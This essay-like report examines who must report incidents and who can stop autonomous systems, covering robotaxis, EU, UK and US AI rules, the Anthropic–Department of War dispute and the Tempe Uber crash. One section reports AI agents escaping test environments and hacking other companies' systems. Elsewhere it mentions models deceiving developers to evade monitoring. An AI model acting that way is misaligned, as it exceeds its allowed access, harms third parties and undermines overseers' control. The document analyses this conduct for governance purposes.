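The order works well when a pattern is visible in the crashes. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, an autonomy vendor with an estimated 200 cars, some of which carry passengers through Uber's app in Dallas. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. The agency learned of all of them through the order. Videos showed the cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for traffic ahead and hitting objects that stuck out into the lane. Each car had a human supervisor in the driver's seat, and one person allegedly had a minor injury.

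None of these crashes would have attracted much attention alone, but together they led NHTSA to suspect that the software was both too assertive and not competent enough. Avride wrote the software, so it was the right company to investigate. The document mentions Uber only to explain where the cars were working. If the problem had been that Uber kept sending the cars to streets they handled badly, crash reports from Avride would have been an indirect way to find out, although NHTSA did say that it would look at "operational" factors as well as technical ones.

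### How aviation does it

Under US rules, an aircraft's operator must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident and file a written report within ten days. It must also preserve the wreckage and the flight recorders until investigators take over. In the Buffalo crash, Colgan had these duties rather than Continental because Colgan was the operator.

The rules define the operator as anyone who "causes or authorizes" the flight, which on its own might include an airline that sets its partner's schedule. In practice, there is little doubt about who must report, because the FAA already requires a single certificate holder to have operational control. Robotaxis have no equivalent certificate, which is one reason NHTSA has to list by name the companies that must report.

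Aircraft operators must also notify the NTSB of some events in which nobody is hurt and nothing breaks, such as a pilot becoming too ill to fly or an airliner landing on a taxiway. A similar rule for robotaxis would list dangerous events, such as passing a stopped school bus or entering a level crossing against the lights, that companies would have to report even if they caused no harm. Such a list would avoid most of the burden that worries NHTSA, because companies wouldn't have to decide what counts as a near miss.

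The operator doesn't need to know the cause or even have most of the facts before notifying the NTSB, because the board then collects evidence from everyone involved.

### Britain's incident inspectors

Britain plans something similar for self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act provides for inspectors who will investigate incidents to learn how to prevent others, without assigning blame. They will be able to enter premises, take evidence and require people to provide information. This suits a service run by several companies, because an inspector could collect Waymo's driving records, the fleet company's repair log and Uber's messages without waiting for any of them to decide that the incident was its responsibility.

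An inspector has to hear about an incident before investigating it. The Act lets the government impose duties to share information on both the self-driving entity and the licensed operator, so two companies could have to report the same incident, each from what it knows. Future regulations will set the details. The scheme is designed for authorised vehicles, so it may not cover London's first pilot services.

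### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives the main reporting duty to the provider of a high-risk system. Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product rules) of the country where the incident happened.

A serious incident is one in which the system's malfunction or use leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 interprets malfunction broadly to include misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour (Hunton, *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*).

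The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the incident, and in any case normally within 15 days of when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The limit falls to 10 days if someone has died and to two if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. If a deployer's knowledge can start the provider's deadline, the rule is stricter than NHTSA's, and a provider could miss the deadline because its customer was slow to report the incident to it. But "where applicable" could also mean that the deployer's knowledge matters only when the deployer itself has to report.

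Deployers have their own duty under Article 26(5). A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duty to report. A deployer that has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed must also tell the provider and the authority, and stop using it.

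These rules give the first step to the deployer, which sees how the system affects people, and most of the second to the provider, which can work out why. This is sensible, but a deployer may see only one odd result. A hospital that gets one wrong reading from a diagnostic system may dismiss it as chance, while the provider would recognise a fault if 30 hospitals told it about the same error. Reed and colleagues think commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason that companies in the supply chain don't share such knowledge. Some risks also come from how several companies' technologies interact, so they may not appear until a business uses the system.

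Whether the shop from the earlier example must report an incident depends on whether its agent's use is high-risk. If the agent ranks job applicants and rejects everyone over 50, the shop, as the provider, must report itself for a serious incident, because age discrimination breaches a fundamental right. If the same agent empties the shop's bank account by paying false refunds, neither article applies, because refunds are not a high-risk use.

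### When the EU duties start

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the original start date for the provider's duty. A week before that, the EU brought an amending law into force, the AI Omnibus. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates for the duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

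Article 26(5) clearly moves to these dates, but Article 73 might have started on time. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes the delay as covering most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. However, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are also in Chapter III, and a duty to report incidents with high-risk systems has very little effect until those rules apply. A cautious provider would prepare to report now, though an authority would have trouble punishing one that didn't.

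The guidance was supposed to be ready for the earlier date. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) said that companies could comment on the draft until 7 November 2025 and that the final version should apply from August 2026.

Since August 2025, Article 55 has imposed a separate duty on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has published a reporting form and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

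The EU's voluntary code of practice for model developers adds reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with a very large amount of computing. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

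The definition is narrow. It covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control over a model, but only if either results in death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The only category that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out doesn't count.

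New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to frontier developers but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

Neither law requires anything from a business that only uses a model, although in California any member of the public may report an incident. A cloud host has no duty as a host under any of these laws. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also develop models, so they may have to report incidents involving their own models, but they have no duty to report those involving another developer's model in the same data centre.

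| Rule | Model developer | Cloud host | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Only if it is also the provider of the high-risk system | No | Only if it is also the provider, or can't reach the provider |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | No | No | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, for the most capable models | No | No |
| SB 53 | Yes, for frontier models | No | No |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes, for frontier models | No | No |

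A developer can report only the incidents it knows about, and none of the rules that require developers to report also requires the cloud host to inform them. Article 26(5) requires deployers to tell providers about incidents, but only for high-risk systems and not before December 2027.

### The agents that left their test environments

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and into other companies' systems. Reed and colleagues cite a report in The Times on 22 July that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival's platform by itself. These cases are an unusually good test of the reporting rules because the developer was also the deployer and the agents were not working for a customer, so one company filled two of the usual three roles.

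The companies that could see the event were still not the ones that could explain it. A company whose system an agent has entered may notice strange activity in its logs, but it cannot easily tell an escaped test from a human criminal. The developer has records of what the agent did, but it must check them to realise that the agent has left the test. If the agent used a cloud company's machines, that company might get the first complaint. The developers had put the facts together by the time they disclosed the incidents, but others may have noticed something first.

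The company that suffered the intrusion may have had its own duty to report. Under EU data protection law, for example, it would have had 72 hours to tell a data protection authority if the intruder had reached personal data and put people at risk. That authority could therefore hear about an AI incident before any AI regulator did, from a company that didn't know AI was involved.

It is unclear whether the developers had a duty to report. Article 73 would not have applied, because an agent under test is not a high-risk system on the market. SB 53 would have required a report if an agent had deceived its developer in the way the law describes, but it does not require one for breaking into someone else's computers unless people are hurt or the damage is catastrophic. The RAISE Act had not yet taken effect. The remaining possibility is Article 55, which would require OpenAI or Anthropic to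 report to the AI Office if it covered the model and the harm was serious enough.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers a developer's own testing of its agents, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". An agent that has entered another company's live system is in the real world, but the exception seems meant for planned trials. The argument for exemption is much weaker if the model was already on sale when the incident happened. It would also be odd if a developer had to report an intrusion by a customer's agent but not one by its own.

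The Next Web wrote that by mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The duty to report incidents was already a year old when the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, 11 days after the report in The Times.

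Both companies deserve some credit for telling the public. But a public announcement is a poor substitute for a report to an authority, because the developer chooses when to announce and what to leave out.

### Three facts about one scrape

The hardest incidents to report are those in which no company knows enough to see that anything reportable has happened. Consider an evening ride in Austin. The next morning, each of three companies has one piece of information:

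- Uber has a message from the passenger, who felt a bump on a turn at about 9.40 and wondered if the car had touched something.
- Avomo has found a fresh scrape along the rear door, with a strip of reflective tape stuck in it. Nobody at the depot knows when or where it happened.
- Waymo has a record showing that its system was driving at 9.40 and felt a small jolt, which the software classed as rough road.

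Uber's passenger has not described any damage or injury. Avomo's scrape could have come from a pillar in the depot, where a car might be under manual control. Waymo's jolt looks like thousands of others. On these facts alone, none of the three companies has a crash to report, and NHTSA's order does not cover Uber or Avomo anyway.

Anyone who had all three facts would suspect that the car had clipped a bicycle while driving itself. Since NHTSA counts unverified information as notice, that suspicion would probably require a report within five days. But the order does not require any of the companies to ask the others for information. Waymo has not received notice, so it is not late, and it could remain in compliance as long as nobody forwards it the passenger's message or a photograph of the door.

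The cyclist could end this by complaining, if they were well enough and knew whom to contact. Otherwise, somebody at the depot would have to wonder about the tape. Avomo could be told to send Waymo a photograph of any new damage before cleaning the car, and Uber could be told to forward any message that mentions a bump. Waymo could then compare both with the jolt at 9.40. That would take a few minutes, but the companies would have to keep checking scrapes and bumps even though many would turn out to be insignificant.

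## Who can stop the system

Suppose the three companies in Austin do compare the passenger's message, the scrape and the jolt, and conclude that a Waymo clipped a bicycle while turning. Every other Waymo in the city runs the same software and could make the same mistake that evening, so someone has to decide whether the cars keep driving.

To stop a system, a company needs stop authority, the right to halt it, which may come from a contract, a permit or a law. It also needs the technical means, such as a command that reaches a moving car, and information showing that a stop is due. Finally, it needs a reason to accept the revenue lost while a robotaxi is parked.

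Knowledge of a fault and the power to stop the cars can lie with different companies. Suppose an Avomo mechanic finds that the bracket under a roof sensor has worked loose on three cars. Avomo can hold back only the cars in its depot. Waymo can halt the whole fleet, but it won't know about the brackets until Avomo tells it. Uber may have a contractual right to insist that unsafe cars stay off the road, but nobody at Uber inspects them. If Avomo earns a fee for every car that is ready by morning, it loses money by reporting the problem. Regional airlines had a similar difficulty when cancelling an unsafe flight could cost them money.

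### From one car to a whole fleet

A robotaxi service can stop at several levels, and no company in Austin controls them all.

| Stop | Who can order it in Austin | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| One car pulls over | Waymo, through its software or its staff | The rest of the fleet |
| The vendor grounds the fleet | Waymo | Nothing, once the cars have parked |
| The operator keeps cars in the depot | Avomo | Cars already on the road |
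| The app stops offering the cars | Uber | Trips under way |
| A manufacturer recalls the cars or the software | Jaguar or Waymo, or NHTSA if they refuse | Often the whole fleet, while the company prepares a fix |
| A regulator suspends or narrows a permit | The state | Cars in other states |

Only Waymo can remotely stop a car that is already moving, so if Uber receives a report of weak brakes, it needs someone at Waymo who will answer immediately and believe the report.

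A recall requires a company to fix a defect, but not necessarily to take its cars off the road. Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers in Austin after the recall over school buses. The company that decides on a recall may also be unable to carry it out. Lucid, for example, makes the final decision on recalls under its contract with Uber but cannot rewrite Nuro's software.

### California bars Waymo from its freeways

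On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymos entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

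The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. Similar incidents had happened on 18 May, and Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reported that the problem had continued despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's attempts to correct it. The new restriction lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and its cars hit nothing in the construction zones.

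The order applies only in California, but Waymo stopped selling driverless freeway rides everywhere it offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo told Paoletto that it wanted to evaluate its performance (2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It kept its cars running on city streets and continued freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel.

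Waymo says its wider pause began on 11 November, the day of the order. Potter wrote in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the pause came days later. Potter may have dated it later because neither the order nor the pause became public until 17 November. Waymo's date is more specific, but only Waymo can confirm it.

Even on the earlier date, the wider pause came six days after the cars entered the construction closure. Waymo already had the right to stop, controlled the software and held its cars' records. It may have needed the time to find out what had gone wrong, but a company can pause first and investigate afterwards. Carrying on probably became harder to justify on 11 November, because Waymo had lost its Californian freeway rides anyway and would have had trouble defending itself if a car had then hit a road worker in Phoenix.

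The pause also affected Uber's customers in Austin, where people can book a Waymo only through Uber. They lost driverless freeway trips because of incidents in California. Kelety's report mentions no decision by Uber. Atlanta, the other city where Uber sells Waymo rides, was not among the five areas with freeway service.

Uber dispatches the cars in Austin, so it could have kept them off freeway trips itself. But it would have had to act on news reports, because Waymo holds the driving records that show whether the cars in Texas were likely to make the same mistake. A California regulator has no power over Texas roads. The quickest way to stop the same behaviour in five places at once was therefore for Waymo to use its control of the software, and nobody outside Waymo could have forced it to do so in all five with a single order.

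### Suspending an authorisation in Britain

Under section 8 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the government can vary, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation. For example, it could vary the authorisation so that the car may no longer drive itself on motorways, much as California did with freeways.

The government can do any of these at any time if the self-driving entity (the company responsible for how the car drives) agrees. Without that agreement, it normally needs one of three grounds:

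- The vehicle has not met a requirement of its authorisation.
- The vehicle has committed a traffic infraction.
- The vehicle can no longer drive itself safely and legally in all the places and conditions that the authorisation covers.

If the government only suspects that one of these applies, it can suspend or temporarily vary the authorisation while it investigates. It must lift the suspension or variation when the investigation ends, unless it needs a little longer to act on its findings.

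One authorisation can cover every vehicle of a type, so a single car running a red light might give the government grounds to suspend a whole fleet. The government doesn't have to use this power, and the self-driving entity can appeal to a tribunal if a suspension is unreasonable.

Normally the government must announce its intention, give reasons and consider the self-driving entity's reply before acting. If the danger is too urgent for that, it can suspend first and consider the reply afterwards. This order suits an emergency because a mistaken delay may kill someone, which is worse than the money lost through a mistaken suspension.

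The Act deals less well with a service that several companies run. A suspension takes effect when the government issues a notice to the self-driving entity, unless the notice gives a later time. The licensed operator, whose staff look after the journeys, may have to learn of the suspension from the self-driving entity or from a public register. The government must update the register "as soon as possible" and set requirements to reduce the chance of someone unknowingly using a car after its authorisation has changed.

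An official examiner can also stop a self-driving car because of its operator. Under section 92, the examiner may test the car on the road and prohibit it from driving itself. A breach of the operator's licensing rules counts as a defect for this purpose, so the examiner could impose a prohibition even if the car's software works perfectly.

Schedule 1 of the Act covers a vendor that has ceased to exist. Suppose an autonomy vendor that is also the self-driving entity goes out of business and leaves a fleet company with 200 cars. The software may still drive them, but nobody will correct its faults, and the government has no company to notify. The government can then suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the usual notice, and the decision takes effect when the government publishes it.

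The backstop provides the right to stop the cars, but somebody still needs a way to bring them in. The fleet company could bring them in if it has its own way of recalling them to the depot, but not if every command has to go through the vendor's servers.

### Stopping an AI agent

The shop from the earlier examples has a customer-service agent that issues refunds. If the agent runs on a developer's model in a cloud company's data centre, it can also be stopped at several levels.

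| Stop | Who can order it | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't carry out one action | The developer, by training the model to refuse; the shop, by limiting its payment system | The rest of the task |
| The shop cancels the task | The shop | Other tasks, and the effects of steps already taken |
| Somebody revokes the agent's credentials | Whoever issued them, such as the shop or its bank | The model, which can no longer reach that system |
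| A supplier cuts off the shop | The cloud host, or the developer if it controls the account | The same model, for other customers |
| The developer withdraws the model | The developer | Any copy on a system that the developer cannot reach |

Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let an agent into other systems. Revoking them is often the best emergency stop for an agent that is ignoring instructions, because it does not depend on the agent's cooperation. But the shop's agent may hold keys from a bank, a courier and an email provider, so the shop needs a list of those keys before anything goes wrong.

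The developer and the cloud host can stop more than the shop can, but they usually know less about the particular task. A sudden burst of refunds could be a malfunction or the result of a product recall, and only the shop can easily tell which. But the developer may be the first to notice a fault that affects thousands of customers if each has seen only one strange refund. The AI Act's duty on deployers to stop using a dangerous system will not cover the shop's refund agent.

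### When stopping does harm

If Waymo ordered every car in Austin to halt immediately, some would stop in traffic lanes, on bridges or in front of ambulances. Passengers might have to get out beside a motorway, which is how Emily Normandin-Parker died after her human driver pulled over. Unless the brakes are failing, it is usually safer for the cars to take no new bookings, finish their trips or find somewhere safe to park, and stay parked. Because the right order depends on the fault, the company that understands the fault should make the decision.

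When the fleet stops, Uber has to find stranded passengers another car, and Avomo has to collect the stopped vehicles. If Waymo grounds the fleet without telling them, Uber's staff won't be able to explain to passengers what happened. A partial stop such as California's causes much less trouble, because a car that avoids freeways can still finish the trip, though more slowly.

An AI agent that stops halfway can leave matters worse than if it had never started. Suppose a travel agency's agent is moving 40 passengers to a different flight. For each one, it gives up the old seat and then buys a new one. If the cloud host cuts the agency off between those two steps because of a possible rule violation, a passenger is left without a seat, and only the agency knows it.

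The agency can reduce this risk by making the agent buy the new seat first and keep a record that would let a person finish the job. A supplier can help by refusing new tasks before it interrupts tasks already under way, unless the agent is doing serious damage. But the agency cannot assume that its suppliers will do this. If it cannot survive a sudden stop, it should have another way to do the work before it gives the agent any of it.

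### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, argued that Anthropic's control over its model Claude was itself a danger. The department often received Claude through other companies, so the dispute is a useful test of who can end a model's use.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude through the software company Palantir since November 2024, according to a federal court's March 2026 preliminary injunction ruling. From March 2025, the department also used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. Other contractors built Claude into their own products.

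Anthropic's terms for the department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

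On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be labelled a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work. He also raised the possibility of instead using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

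In a memorandum justifying the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no support for this warning. Judge Rita Lin recorded as undisputed that Anthropic could not reach, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems. Anthropic also could not see what the department asked Claude. The two prohibitions were "a purely contractual limit".

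Anthropic therefore had a right to object, but it lacked the information to know when someone was breaking its terms and the means to stop them. It could not switch off the current model, though it could refuse to provide the next version. Deployed models do not change by themselves. To update one, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the department test before anyone uses it.

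Anthropic could not block individual requests from the military, but it had more control over its commercial model, which includes safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity as it happens. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government so that the agency could use the model for its work.

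Unlike Anthropic, the government had the means to stop the system. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the General Services Administration, which buys for the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service. State Department officials gave instructions to remove Anthropic as a subcontractor. Managers at the Department of Homeland Security asked for firewall blocks.

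The Department of War took much longer because it had Claude in more of its systems. It allowed 180 days for removal and required Anthropic to keep providing the service for up to six months. In September it was still preparing to move the last classified work by October (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's Shyam Sankar then announced that the replacement was complete and had not affected operations (Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir sells to the department, so Sankar has an interest in presenting the change as smooth. The department considered Anthropic an unacceptable risk, but still needed about seven months to stop using Claude safely.

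### Whether the next version counts as a switch

On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and that the designation did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The department had made a parallel designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to designations under that law go to a different court. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

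Anthropic told the appeal court that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever. Good intentions were no defence because the ruling depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

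The two courts applied different definitions, and their descriptions of Anthropic's control can both be right. Lin described a model that was already running, which Anthropic could not interfere with. The appeal court also considered the next model Anthropic would build. Control over the next version gives Anthropic real power over a customer, but that power takes months to have an effect, and the customer can test the new model before accepting it. This control does not support Michael's fear that Claude might stop working in the middle of an operation.

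Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the 2018 law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a supplier openly enforcing its terms. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, raises a similar concern about ordinary licence terms in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). If a supplier can lose its government work for keeping a restriction that the government dislikes, its competitors have a strong reason not to keep any restrictions of their own.

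The outcome may change. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings before.

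### A vendor's power over its customers

The department's supporters had a broader objection that does not depend on a hidden switch. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a company cannot embed itself in military systems and keep a "private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon but have no such power over Anthropic.

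This is a strong argument against letting a supplier make decisions during an operation. Michael claimed that Anthropic proposed something close to that in December 2025, when its leaders allegedly suggested that the department could call to request an exception to one of the two prohibitions. A commander who has to wait for a company to answer the phone has lost some control. The argument is much weaker against a limit that both sides can read before signing, because the department can plan around it or, as Hegseth pointed out, choose another vendor.

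Commercial customers face the same problem on a smaller scale. Zhang and Xu (2026) modelled it in *Delegation Rights* for an AI agent that works inside someone's account on a website, such as an online shop. If the website can block the agent whenever it likes, it can wait until the user and the agent's developer have spent money on making the agent work there, and then demand better terms. The user and developer expect this, so they spend less in the first place. But if the website can never block the agent, the developer has too little reason to prevent harm to other people.

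Zhang and Xu propose a middle course, in which the website must admit agents that meet a checkable standard for security, record-keeping and the user's ability to revoke access, and may refuse the rest. Their results come from a theoretical model with illustrative numbers, so they don't show how large the effect is. But the reasoning also applies to a vendor that can stop its customers' service. If Waymo could stop the fleet in Austin without giving a reason, it could threaten to do so in any dispute over money.

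Waymo should keep the ability to stop the fleet, because it is the only company that can halt a moving car remotely. The contract could let Waymo do this immediately on safety grounds but require it to explain the decision within a day or two to someone who can check the explanation. British law already treats the government's own urgent suspensions in roughly this way.

The companies would also have to agree on who pays for a false alarm. Suppose Waymo grounds 400 cars for a day, each car would have earned $300, and the suspected fault turns out not to exist. If Waymo had to cover the whole $120,000, it might hesitate the next time. If it paid nothing, its partners would lose money over a decision they had no part in. The companies could share the loss when Waymo had a genuine safety reason and charge Waymo for all of it when it had none. That would leave Waymo free to act quickly and make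 the switch much less useful as a threat.

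## What happens when no company sees the whole system

A company can stop a fleet only after somebody notices that it is dangerous. The danger is hardest to notice when each company's part works as intended and the problem comes from how the parts interact.

### Parts that are safe alone and dangerous together

An interface hazard is a danger that arises from how two parts work together, even though each meets its own specification. Suppose a passenger in Austin books a ride from a bar on a fast four-lane road. Uber's app sends Waymo the correct address. Waymo's software finds nowhere legal to stop outside the bar, so the car parks in the nearest legal spot, on the far side of the road. The passenger, who has seven minutes before the car leaves, runs across. If Uber retested whether its app sends accurate addresses and Waymo retested whether its cars park legally, neither would find a problem.

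Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of the whole system, so a perfectly reliable part can still help cause an accident. Traditional safety analysis, by contrast, looks for the part that might break.

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe lost in December 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was a brief false signal from sensors in the probe's legs as they unfolded during the descent. The software took the signal to mean that the probe had landed, and it shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew that unfolding the legs could cause such a signal, but the software's written requirements didn't mention it. The legs unfolded properly and the software followed its requirements.

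Leveson treats accidents as failures of control. A controller, which may be a person, a company or a program, gives commands, receives feedback and relies on its understanding of the situation. A command can be dangerous in four ways: it is needed but not given, it is given when it is harmful, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. An analyst can check each controller for all four without assuming that anything is broken.

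In the bar example, the harmful command is to park across the road. Uber knows where the passenger is standing and Waymo knows where the car will stop, but neither has told the other. A message between the two systems would fix this, but an engineer testing only one of them would have little reason to think of it.

AI agents can have the same problem. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that breaks a regulation by combining several add-on "skills", each of which has passed a safety review. For instance, one skill might summarise patients' records and another might email summaries to suppliers. The paper also explains that the combination might go untested because the company that tests it bears the cost, while everyone who uses those skills benefits.

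It is unclear how often this happens between companies. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn of failures that "no single organisation's controls can reach" in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. But the firms they consulted seldom connected agents to each other on purpose. When one agent handed a customer to another, it usually passed on the whole conversation, which left little room for misunderstanding. For now, concern about hazards between different companies' agents rests more on prediction than on recorded accidents.

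### When everyone helped to cause the harm

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named a different difficulty the "problem of many hands." When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to identify anyone who is morally responsible for the result. People know what harm occurred, and may understand exactly how, but they cannot agree on whom to blame.

Suppose a robotaxi's tyre bursts on a hot afternoon. Avomo had measured the tread at just above the limit, Waymo had recorded a slight vibration, and Uber had sent the car on one long trip after another. An engineer could fully explain the burst, yet each company could fairly call its own contribution small. With the bar, the problem is that nobody foresees the danger. Once somebody does, the companies can correct it before anyone is hurt, and there may be nobody to blame.

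The two problems need different remedies. Joint and several liability lets the person injured by the tyre collect compensation even if the companies argue about blame for years. It does much less for the passenger outside the bar, because a company can't remove a danger it doesn't know about, however much it would have to pay.

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) give an AI example of the problem of many hands. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction and the developer sold a general-purpose tool, so each can point to the agent's independence as a defence. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts map how each person's choices shaped what the agents did. Their example suits copyright law, where the user's knowledge and intent can matter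 a great deal. The defence is weaker in negligence, as Blycha and colleagues argue.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. Uber had built the driving system and employed the person behind the wheel, so it was both the vendor and the operator, while Volvo had made the car.

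The NTSB published its report on the crash in November 2019. It reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's own records:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg while the car was travelling at 44 mph, and the system classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The system kept changing its classification between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object |
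| 1.5 | The system classed her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | The system found that it could no longer steer round her, and a built-in delay of one second began |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow |
| 0.02 | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hit her at about 39 mph |

The car was about 110 metres from Herzberg when its system first detected her. Braking hard from 44 mph on a dry road takes roughly 30 metres, so the car had plenty of room to stop. But the system discarded her earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings.

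Uber had added the one-second delay because the system often detected dangers that weren't there, and braking hard for each of them would also have been hazardous. The operator was supposed to step in during that second, but she had been looking at her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber's engineers had set it to switch off whenever their system was driving. Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the car's brakes had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with its braking switched on, varying how Herzberg moved. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

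Switching off one of two systems that might conflict was a reasonable way to remove an interface hazard, but it also removed a layer of protection. Uber weakened another layer at about the same time, in late 2017, by cutting the crew from two people to one. The delay in the software made sense only if an alert person was ready to brake, but the single operator had a tedious job and nobody beside her to notice when she stopped watching. The software's failure to retain a pedestrian's earlier positions was a design flaw rather than an interface hazard.

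The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Cameras inside the cars recorded the operators, but managers seldom looked at the recordings. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety manager or safety plan. The NTSB also listed as contributing factors Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

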